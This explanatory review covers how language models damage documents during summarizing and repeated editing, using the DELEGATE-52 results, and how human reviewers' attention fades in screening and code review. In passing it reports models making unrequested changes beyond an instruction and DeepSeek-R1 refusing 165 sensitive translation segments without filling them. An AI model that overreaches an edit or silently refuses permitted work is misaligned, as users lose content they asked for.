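| 61–90 | 20 | 16 | 1 | 3 |

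The summary omits half of the important facts from the middle of the source, but few of the facts it reports are wrong. The checker has to list the important facts before reading the summary, because a checker who has already read it may judge the facts in it to be the important ones.

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing fact is an error only if the reader needed it. A low score for every part of the source may just mean that the summary is short. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) found this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose brief summaries included fewer of the details found in human-written summaries. Comparing parts of the source is still useful if the checker applies the same standard to each.

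If the summary cites page numbers, a quicker first check is to mark which source pages it cites. *ThreadSumm* (2026) made a similar plot for a summary of an online discussion and found that the summary represented all but 6 of the 62 source sentences, with the missing ones spread throughout. If the summary of the 90-page study cited nothing between pages 31 and 60, the checker could look there first. Finding no gap is less informative, because the model may cite page 47 for one figure and still leave out the acquisition.

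## What repeated editing does to a document

A model editing a finished report has to preserve every word and figure that the instruction doesn't mention. If it rewrites the whole file, each edit can introduce errors anywhere in the report, including in parts a reviewer has already checked.

Suppose the market report has 600 correct units, and the model wrongly alters one unit in 1,000 each time it rewrites the file. One rewrite would introduce 0.6 errors on average, and ten would introduce about six, the same number as in a first draft with a 1% error rate.

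### How DELEGATE-52 works

Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for repeated editing, in April 2026. Damage from editing is hard to measure because an edited document is supposed to differ from the original. DELEGATE-52 therefore uses pairs of instructions that cancel out. For example, the first instruction might be to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second to merge the files again with the entries in their original order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. If the first edit would destroy information, such as the order of the entries, the model has to record that information in a separate file.

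Each pair makes one round trip, or two interactions. The researchers chained ten round trips, each starting from the previous one's output, and rotated through 5 to 10 pairs per document. They opened a new session for every instruction, so any self-conditioning had to come from errors in the files rather than from conversation history. The documents came from 52 domains, including computer code, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Most had 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or about three to eight pages. The model also received irrelevant files, as it might in a shared office folder.

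For each domain, a program splits the document into parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and scores their similarity to the original from 0 to 100. The researchers checked that removing parts lowers the score roughly in proportion, though a score of 80 doesn't mean that exactly 20% of the statements are wrong. More general scoring methods were less reliable. When GPT-5.4 judged versions of about the same length as the original, the rank correlation between its ratings and the specialized scores was only 0.47. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals.

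### Results for 19 models

The table shows six of the 19 models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with at least one in ten round trips | Share of all losses from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
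| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 15.8% | 60.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 25.3% | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Python code was the main exception, losing less than 1% on average, while strong models lost 19% to 34% across all domains, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. In a separate test of single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents full of repeated structures and numbers were damaged less than ordinary prose. Science and engineering files averaged a score of 97.3, and everyday documents averaged 89.9. Splitting, merging and sorting into categories did more damage than local changes to the wording.

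Longer documents lost more. The researchers cut documents from five domains to six sizes and gave GPT-5.4 the same edits for each size, without irrelevant files:

| Document size | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7 | 84.0 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
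| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

The gap between the smallest and largest documents grew from 7 points to more than 31. The researchers say that document size and the number of edits multiply each other's effect, but ordinary compounding would produce a gap like this. If every round trip did as much damage as the first, the 1,000-token documents would end at 76% and the 10,000-token documents at 35%. The market report has about 40,000 tokens, four times as many as the largest document tested.

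### Why the average loss slows down

GPT-5.4's average score in the main experiment was 94.3 after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. If every round trip had preserved 94.3% of what was left, the score after ten would have been about 56 (0.943^10 ≈ 0.56). The first round trip lowered the score by 5.7%, but the tenth lowered it by only 0.8% of what remained.

In a longer experiment with 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score kept falling, from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

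The slowdown may be partly because documents differ in difficulty. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% of what remains in each round trip. The average is again 94.3% after one round trip, but about 65% after ten. The average loss slows because the easy documents make up a growing share of what is left, even though the rate of loss stays the same in every document.

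Repetition is another likely reason the loss slows down. Each document had only 5 to 10 pairs of instructions, so some came up more than once in ten round trips. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair ten times, it finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it rotated through different pairs on the same documents. A model may damage the document the first time it makes a given edit and then change little when it repeats that edit. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar when a model repeatedly reprocessed single sentences. When the model always chose the most probable next token, the wording usually settled into a fixed form or a short cycle. The loss may not slow down as much for a person who asks for a different change each time.

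### Rare large failures

Most of the loss came from the critical failures in the table, although the averages make it look gradual. GPT-5.4 had no critical failures in 45% of its runs. In the other 55%, they lowered the score by an average of about 48 points per run. Smaller drops lowered it by only about six points per run, averaged over all runs. Few documents scored near the average of 71.5, because many stayed close to the original and others lost nearly half their content.

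Critical failures also clustered in certain runs. If every round trip had carried the same 13.9% risk as the first, 78% of GPT-5.4's runs would have had at least one critical failure, instead of 55%. A document that has come through several edits undamaged may therefore be easier than average to edit, but a new kind of edit can still cause a large loss.

Other evidence points to more gradual damage. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase clinical notes five times, each time starting from the previous version. The researchers then trained other models on the notes. Those models' predictions of whether a patient would return to the hospital stayed about as accurate, but they got steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on fine detail. These results are averages over many notes, so they could hide sudden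 losses in individual ones.

### Missing content and wrong content

The researchers divided the damage into deletion, where content is missing, and corruption, where it is present but wrong. For example, if a ledger of 100 entries has 90 after editing and scores 70 out of 100, the ten missing entries account for 10 of the 30 points lost, and the other 20 count as corruption.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for weak models such as GPT-4o, compared with 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method probably understates deletion somewhat, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the number of entries unchanged. When the researchers instead labeled individual failures by type, deletion accounted for 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT-4o's, a smaller difference in the same direction.

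Deletions are easier to notice because the document gets shorter. The stronger models are more likely to return a document that has the right length and headings but contains wrong entries.

### Objections to the benchmark

Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not as a measure of how AI systems perform in normal use. No one checked the document between steps, though many people would in practice. The harness, the software that lets a model run code and handle files, was also basic. Microsoft expects production systems to do better because they add verification steps and specialized tools, but its notes include no scores for them.

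In the original experiments, all four models tested with tools in the basic harness did worse than they had without tools. GPT-5.4's final score, for example, was 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score to 77.8. This is easy to do in practice by giving the model only the files it needs.

A more basic limitation is that every edit must be reversible. This rules out requests such as "make the tone more formal", which have no exact inverse. It also means each score covers two edits, and the second may be harder than anything a person would normally ask for. If both do equal damage, GPT-5.4 initially preserves about 97% of the content per edit. But the benchmark may overestimate some models, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. An AI judge found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six.

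The scores are also out of date. The top score among OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, and the newest models in the study date from early 2026. Current models probably do better, but later work suggests that the problem remains. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks published in July, tested several combinations of models and harnesses and found that performance fell substantially when tasks required the model to keep track of more steps or preserve the document's structure. The tasks didn't involve repeated passes over one document, so the results can't show how quickly damage now builds up.

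### Where damage falls in one long pass

DELEGATE-52 measures how damage depends on the number of edits and the size of the document, but not where in the document the damage occurs. Larger documents could score lower because of errors near the end, or because they have more entries that a model can misplace anywhere.

Translation shows the effect of position more clearly, because a model has to work through the whole text in order. *Enhancing Document-level Translation of Large Language Model via Translation Mixed-instructions* (2024) reported that the translation models of the time had trouble with sentences in the middle and at the end of documents. It also reported that training a model on texts of different lengths made quality consistent up to 2,048 tokens.

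Marmonier and colleagues, who found almost no decline with position in newer models, also compared two ways of translating the same Wikipedia articles with Llama 4 Scout. The model's output differed from the final human-edited version by about 26 edits per 100 words when it translated one segment at a time, with up to five earlier sentences as context, and by about 27 when it translated whole articles in one pass. The difference was not significant, so translating articles of about 30 sentences in one pass did no measurable harm. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best translations, but the comparison leaves out 165 segments on sensitive topics that it refused to translate. A person using its translation would need to notice those gaps.

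Much longer texts did cause problems in *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026), which tested how well a model could pair each segment of a classical text with its counterpart in an existing English translation. The model must copy the English exactly, so the task tests whether it can reproduce a long text without changing or misplacing anything. Metzger ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in a single call, as an agent that could write code and check its work, and as an agent whose output a second model reviewed. The table shows how many of the human editors' pairings each setup recovered in ten Pali discourses of up to about 6,600 words.

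| Method | Whole discourses | Chunks of about 850 words |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 71.5% | 93.4% |
| Agent | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Agent with reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% |

Nearly all of the difference on whole discourses came from the three longest. The results for chunks favor splitting up long documents, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because Metzger used the correct answers to find the English for each chunk and the chunks contained fewer unrelated notes.

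In one discourse, the agent shifted the English for 63 consecutive segments by one position. The run began about a third of the way through and ended near the middle, so someone who checked only the last pages would have missed it. The agent missed 66 of the discourse's 357 scored pairings (18%), and the reviewer's corrections recovered 59 of them, so most of the errors came from this one shift.

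The same could happen in a table in the market report. If the model skips a cell, every later figure in the column may be genuine but belong to the wrong company. The number of rows could still be right, and each figure would appear somewhere in the source. To find the error, a reviewer would have to check a company's name and figure together against the source.

### Rewriting the whole file or changing a few lines

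The alignment study also shows that a model can change text when it retypes it. On 452 shorter passages, the single call returned 15 invalid outputs, mostly because it had altered the English slightly while copying. It added quotation marks, "corrected" unusual spellings of names and, in one case, dropped a 12-word phrase from a list of similar ones. The agent returned no invalid outputs, and in 445 of 452 sessions it used code to cut the passages out of the supplied text instead of retyping them.

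An editing tool can work the same way. In a targeted edit, the model specifies which lines to replace and with what, and ordinary software makes the change. Every other line stays as it was because the model never rewrites it. DELEGATE-52's results with tools show that giving a model access to code doesn't guarantee this, since the model can still rewrite the file or write code that moves entries to the wrong place.

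*PatchWrite* (2026) compared targeted edits with rewrites of whole sections in short scientific articles. Both methods fixed the original problem, but readers preferred the targeted version in all 16 pairs where the facts were supposed to stay the same. The test was small and used only one model. It also used ideal patches rather than ones a model had proposed, so it shows the advantage of leaving other text alone but not how often a model finds the right lines to change.

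Asking a model for small changes can help, but enforcing them with software is more reliable. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined code repairs by five frontier models. Many repairs worked but changed far more than necessary, for example by adding defensive checks or altering what the program returned. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced these unnecessary changes.

Unwanted changes may be harder to prevent in essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), gpt-5-mini revised essays in response to expert feedback. Even when told to make minimal edits, it moved the essays further from their original meaning than human writers did, as measured with a small model that represents meaning numerically. This is evidence of needless change but not necessarily of error, because changes in style can also affect the measure.

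Targeted edits can change too little. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) describes an analyst who finds that a workbook lists California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. A model making the correction has to update the workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions based on the figure, while leaving the raw records and the other months unchanged. If it fixes only the workbook, the files will contradict each other. In the market report, someone who corrects the market size on page 8 should also search for the old figure elsewhere and for any growth rates calculated from it.

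### Comparing versions

An edited document, unlike a first draft, can be checked against a previous version. Software can find every change in seconds, and the reviewer then has to read only the changes.

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison with the previous version | Every change to the text | Places that should have changed but didn't |
| Counts of rows, headings and citations | Missing or duplicated items | Wrong values and shifted rows |
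| Lists of all numbers and names in both versions | Altered, lost or invented figures | Correct figures in the wrong place |
| Exact match of all text outside the request | Changes that nobody asked for | Errors inside the edited part |

Software can do the last check automatically. If the instruction is to shorten chapter 3, the software can show the model the whole report but accept only a new chapter 3 and insert it into the old file, so the other chapters can't change. If the instruction is to reorder paragraphs, the software can check that every old paragraph still appears exactly once, in any order.

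Comparing the visible text is not enough to check an edited office file. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word documents, exposes failures that comparisons of text or screenshots miss. For example, a chart may look right while the data behind it are out of date. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends checking the result with a different method from the one that produced it. For an office file, that means reopening the saved file in a separate program instead of asking the model whether it made the change correctly.

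These checks become much weaker when an edit changes every sentence, as a change of tone or a translation does. A full comparison marks the whole document as changed, and a small change in meaning is easy to overlook. Kaliutau (2026) measured this with AI judges in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. He changed one claim in each of 80 passages, for instance by making it more certain, frequent or precise, and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. He then repeated the test, keeping the altered sentence word for word but rewriting the text around it. The judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the rewritten passages.

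A short checklist of the text's exact claims lowered the rate of wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. For the market report, the list might include whether sales "may" or "will" fall, how often a problem occurs, and whether a figure is exact or approximate. Editing substance and style in separate passes also helps, so that a new figure doesn't go unnoticed among hundreds of rewordings.

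A single pass can do most of the damage, so the best time to compare versions is after every pass, while the reviewer can still return to the old one. The reviewer should also keep the last version that someone checked against the sources and compare the final report with it, because ten sets of changes that may each look harmless can together turn "about 4%, according to one survey" into "4%". When there are too many changes to read, the reviewer has to check a sample chosen to allow for damage that comes in long runs.

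## Whether reviewers' attention fades with time on task

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each claim needs two hours to check a sample of 60 claims from the market report. If attention fades during that time, the reviewer will find a smaller share of the errors in the claims checked last, and the end of the report will look more accurate than it is. Psychologists have measured such declines in laboratories since the 1940s. Field studies of people who search for rare targets at work have mostly found small declines or none.

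### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved in regular steps, and the observers had to report each time it made an occasional double step. Mackworth reported in 1948 that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. This decline in detecting rare targets as time on a monitoring task increases is called the vigilance decrement.

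*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

The decline tends to be larger when events come quickly and observers have to compare each one with a standard they remember, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions also found declines in slow tasks and in tasks that didn't rely on memory.

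Having to remember what to look for may matter mainly because recalling it takes time. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) had students watch pairs of colored letters for 40 minutes. One group had to remember which combinations were targets, while the other only had to compare the two letters on the screen. The memory group's performance declined more than the other group's only when the researchers counted slow responses as misses. A reviewer without a deadline can take the extra time.

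Mackworth's double jumps also lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away could not catch them later. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when targets stay in view. A wrong figure on page 50 stays on the page, which is one reason to expect a smaller decline in document review.

### Poorer discrimination or a stricter threshold

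A reviewer who finds fewer errors late in a session may have become worse at telling wrong claims from correct ones, or more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

Suppose each claim looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong claims look more suspicious on average, but some correct claims look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer flags every claim that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the difference between how suspicious wrong and correct claims look on average, measured in standard deviations.

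The table shows results for 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, if suspicion follows a normal distribution. It gives the threshold as a distance above the average suspicion for correct claims.

| | *d*′ | Threshold | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 2.0 | 1.2 | 16 of 20 (79%) | 113 of 980 (11.5%) |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 2.0 | 1.8 | 12 of 20 (58%) | 35 of 980 (3.6%) |
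| Later, with poorer discrimination | 1.4 | 1.2 | 12 of 20 (58%) | 113 of 980 (11.5%) |

The detection rate falls from 79% to 58% in both cases, and only the number of false flags shows why. An analyst can calculate discrimination from the two percentages:

***d*′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-flag rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. At the start of the session, this gives 0.8 − (−1.2) = 2.0.

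A reviewer whose threshold for flagging errors has become too strict should flag anything doubtful and let a second check remove the false flags. This would help much less if the reviewer had become worse at telling errors from correct text, because many of the extra flags would be false. That reviewer would need a rest, easier access to the sources or someone to take over.

Many vigilance experiments can't separate poorer discrimination from greater caution. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers often report only the share of targets that people detect. Counting false alarms doesn't help if there are hardly any to begin with. Someone who starts with one false alarm in 1,000 events can become more cautious without visibly changing that rate, and the fall in detection will then look like poorer discrimination.

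Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that avoided this problem. Participants watched a series of words and reported the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers included some animals that don't have four legs, which people often reported by mistake. The researchers compared responses to these words with responses to the targets and found that participants' threshold for reporting a word had become stricter over time, but their ability to tell the two kinds of word apart had not declined.

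Klein and Feltmate don't accept that this holds for every task. They also discuss a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while, for instance by daydreaming. During such a lapse, people neither report targets nor raise false alarms, which can look like a mixture of poorer discrimination and a stricter threshold. When researchers allowed for lapses in one large data set, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of discrimination. A reviewer who has a lapse might read a whole page without taking it in, and would then need to reread that page.

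### Breast screening in England

The best evidence that experts can work for hours without missing more comes from English breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analyzed the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 1,069,566 women, which 360 experts had examined in their ordinary work. The experts set their own pace and breaks. The researchers numbered each expert's cases from the last break of at least 20 minutes. They used records of cancers that appeared within three years of screening to count those the experts had missed.

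Over 200 consecutive cases, which took most experts more than two hours, neither the number of cancers found per 1,000 women nor the share of cancers found fell significantly. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th, mainly because of fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The researchers think the experts applied a stricter threshold and searched for less time, but did not get worse at telling cancer from non-cancer.

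The recall rate would also have fallen if the most suspicious mammograms had tended to come first. The researchers could check this because the data came from a trial in which two experts examined every woman's mammograms, and in one arm the second expert went through each batch in reverse order. If the early cases had been more suspicious, the recall rate would have fallen for one expert and risen for the other. It fell for both, and both also became faster. The comparison covers only the first 60 cases, but within that range it rules out differences between early and late cases as the explanation.

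The recall rate still fell later in the session when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a certain length. Without this restriction, the rate could fall because experts who work fast and recall few women choose longer sessions, leaving only them at the late positions.

The trial was originally meant to reduce the harm from a vigilance decrement. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explains that if two experts read a batch in the same order and their attention fades at the same point, both will be less attentive to the same women's mammograms. With opposite orders, their attention would fade on different women's mammograms, so one expert could catch what the other missed. Changing the order did not increase the number of cancers found.

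These results apply to experts who chose to continue. Those who felt tired could stop, so the study can't show what would have happened if everyone had been required to read 200 cases.

### Breast screening in Norway

A much larger set of readings from Norway points to a small decline in detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their estimates, adjusted for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists.

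| Cases since the last break | Cancers correctly flagged, per 1,000 readings | False alarms, per 1,000 readings | Share of cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 54 | 88.6% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 46 | 86.9% |
| 200 | 3.6 | 39 | 84.8% |

At the 200th case, the radiologists flagged 0.4 fewer cancers and raised 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings than at the 10th. A stricter threshold can explain most of this change. The *d*′ calculated from the published rates hardly changes, from 2.83 at the 10th case to 2.80 at the 200th. With *d*′ constant, the stricter threshold would have lowered the share of cancers flagged from 88.6% to 85.5%, about four-fifths of the actual fall.

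The Norwegian and English results may conflict less than they appear to, because the English data are compatible with both no decline and one as large as Norway's. In the English study, every five additional cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by an estimated 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to about 8% fewer cancers found, with a range from 21% fewer to 3% more. The Norwegian rate fell 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000.

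The English study was better designed to measure missed cancers. In the Norwegian data, a cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so any cancer that both overlooked was not counted. Backmann and colleagues also suspect that coworkers sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, which radiologists then read first. The first three cases after a break contained almost twice as many correctly flagged cancers as those after the 66th. The adjusted estimates leave out these three cases, but a milder form of the same practice could still affect the rest.

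More complex images may tire readers sooner. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, overall accuracy tended to fall when readers examined more than 50 scans in one batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram.

### Baggage screening and time pressure

European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images of baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at an international airport for about four months. They allowed 22 screeners to continue for up to 60 minutes and kept 19 others at about 20. They measured detection with a system airports already have, which inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of real bags.

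The two groups found almost the same share of these threats, 85.5% in the long sessions and 85.7% in the short ones. Within the long sessions, detection stayed level when the workload was low or average but fell when it was high. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. The comparison provides little evidence about a full hour of screening, because the long sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average and screeners could end them when they felt tired.

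In an earlier airport study, which Buser and colleagues summarize, the share of threats screeners found fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 when they handled more than 5.4 images a minute. It didn't fall at lower workloads.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analyzed a much larger dataset in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, covering 1,482 screeners and 642,035 images that contained an inserted threat. Detection fell slightly even within sessions of about 20 minutes, and more steeply when the workload was high. Screeners found more threats in a quiet room than at the checkpoint, but their performance declined equally in both places. The researchers had no data on false alarms, so they couldn't tell whether the screeners had become worse at recognizing threats or more reluctant to report them.

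Screeners also learn immediately whether they have found or missed an inserted threat. Mackworth's results suggest that this feedback helps to prevent a decline. Document reviewers rarely get such feedback, so their attention may fade more than the airport results suggest.

### Whether breaks help

Breaks restored performance in Mackworth's experiments, but they have helped less in tasks closer to document review. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) found no difference in simulated baggage screening performance between a group that took breaks and one that didn't. In the English cancer screening data, experts recalled more women just after a break, which added false alarms without a clear gain in cancers found. The break seems to have lowered their threshold for recall.

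*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on short breaks at work and found that the breaks slightly increased energy and reduced fatigue. That is a good reason to take breaks, but a reviewer who feels fresher won't necessarily find more errors.

The clearest benefit of short breaks comes from a study of students who had to follow continuous material. In *Sustaining student concentration*, quiz scores without breaks fell from 82.5% at the start of a class to 51.5% at the end. With short breaks, they fell from 81.3% to 55.6%, and the average over the whole class was about nine percentage points higher. The quizzes measured how much students retained, not whether they noticed mistakes. Students also usually can't slow a class down or go back over material, as reviewers can with a document.

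### What carries over to reading a long document

Checking a report resembles reading mammograms in that the reviewer sets the pace and the errors stay in view. Screening found cancer in 0.8% of the English women, which is close to the share of wrong claims in a report with a 1% error rate. Two hours of checking is also within the range the English study covered. These similarities suggest that a skilled reviewer without a deadline should lose little accuracy over two hours.

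The parts of a report depend on one another, unlike the mammograms in a batch. To judge a forecast on page 40, the reviewer may have to remember the market size on page 8 and how the report defined the market. Knowing the earlier pages can make contradictions easier to spot. But a lapse on page 8 can also cause the reviewer to miss an error on page 40, whereas a radiologist's lapse on one woman's mammogram doesn't affect the reading of the next woman's.

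People's minds wander more the longer they work on a task. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of data from individual participants, found this across tasks. In a reading task in *Mind wandering during attention performance*, participants reported more off-task thoughts in the second half than in the first. Readers whose minds wander skip more words and go back less often to correct a misreading.

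Errors in a report also vary more than signs of cancer. Breast-screening experts in England examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and some research suggests that experts can sense an abnormality within a quarter of a second. An invented citation or a figure from the wrong year can look exactly like a correct one, so the reviewer has to open the source. The experts in England became faster without measurably finding fewer cancers, but a reviewer who saves time by opening fewer sources will miss errors that careful reading can't reveal. Signal detection theory calls this a loss of discrimination, meaning the reviewer is less able to tell errors from correct claims, and asking the reviewer to flag more claims won't make up for it.

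Long meetings in which doctors decide on cancer treatments are closer to document review in one respect, because each case requires people to weigh several kinds of evidence. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies in which decisions were better for cases at the start of the meeting. This is weaker evidence than the English trial, because nobody reversed the order of the cases, and the later ones may have been harder or been given less time.

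A stricter threshold for reporting errors is probably the more likely change in a reviewer who keeps checking the sources. One explanation Klein and Feltmate discuss is that people begin a task expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn how rare the targets are. A reviewer who has read about invented citations may start out suspicious, find 20 correct pages and begin letting doubtful claims pass. If the report gets less accurate toward the end, the reviewer would become less suspicious just where more suspicion would help.

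Even so, declines in detection as small as those in the field studies would not hide a large change in accuracy. Suppose the detection rate fell from 88.6% to 84.8%, as it did in Norway, while the true error rate doubled from 2% to 4%. The reviewer would report error rates of 1.8% and 3.4%, so the increase would still be obvious. Detection would have to fall by half to hide the increase completely, and none of these field studies found a decline close to that large.

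Differences between reviewers may distort the results more than one reviewer's fatigue does. In the four-month airport study, differences between screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. If one person checks the first half of the market report and another checks the second, a difference in the share of errors they catch could look like a change in the report's accuracy.

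## Which errors proofreaders, code reviewers and AI checkers miss

Reviewers can miss errors near the end of a document because they spend less time on the last pages, even if they aren't tired. The best evidence of this comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before adding them to a program.

### Files shown first and files shown last

The code-sharing site GitHub lists the files in a pull request (a proposed set of changes) alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.20. This held after controlling for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Test files were a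 possible confounder because they attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a file may receive none because nothing is wrong with it. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, which the participants were not told about. For some participants, the researchers swapped these two files.

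In the Corner Case defect, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount under the documentation, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. In the Missing Break defect, the UK entry in a list of shipping rates by country lacked the command that ends it, so the program continued to the next entry and doubled the cost.

| Defect | Found in the first file | Found in the last file |
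|---|---|---|
| Corner Case | 34 of 56 participants (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing Break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The share of participants who found the Corner Case defect fell from 61% to 36% when its file came last. This is a drop of about two-fifths in the detection rate and 64% in the odds, which are the chance of finding the defect divided by the chance of missing it. For the Missing Break defect, the difference was not statistically significant.

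Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the Corner Case defect takes more mental effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagree, which may be harder after four other files have strained the reviewer's working memory. A programmer can recognize a missing break as a familiar pattern without understanding the rest of the file. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and their results don't establish that position matters more for one defect than the other. Participants also found Missing Break somewhat less often in the last file. If position mattered equally for both defects, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two effects about a quarter of the time.

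Part of the reason may be that participants spent less time on the last file, which was on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. Most participants were also unaware of any effect, since 73% said afterwards that the position of the Corner Case defect hadn't influenced whether they found it. Asking reviewers whether they read the end as carefully as the beginning is therefore not a reliable check.

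*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis of comments on IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial programming tool. Of the 51,566 reviews collected, it used the 9,475 that had comments and more than one changed file. The correlation was in the same direction but weaker, at −0.12. This supports the finding that later files get less attention, but the study didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed.

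Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They assumed that reviewers had missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

This is weak evidence for an effect of position. The measure finds missed bugs in more than half of all files, so it probably counts many fixes unrelated to the earlier review. Also, only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size. The study's result on size is more useful. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%.

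One remedy for the market report could be a second reviewer who starts with the last chapter. In the English breast-screening trial, reversing the order didn't increase the number of cancers found, but the experts had to reach a decision on every case. A document reviewer can skim the last chapter, so the order may matter more for documents.

### Spelling, grammar and meaning

Proofreaders miss some types of error much more often than others. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, asked 48 people to correct passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors. They had seven minutes per passage, which is plenty of time. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning.

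A reader can recognize a misspelling such as "graeter" from the word alone. Errors of meaning take more attention to detect because the reader has to combine several correctly spelled words to notice that the sentence makes no sense. For example, one sentence in the study described masses of ice that move downhill because of snow that is "never" building up. Older participants found as many spelling errors as younger ones but fewer errors of grammar and meaning.

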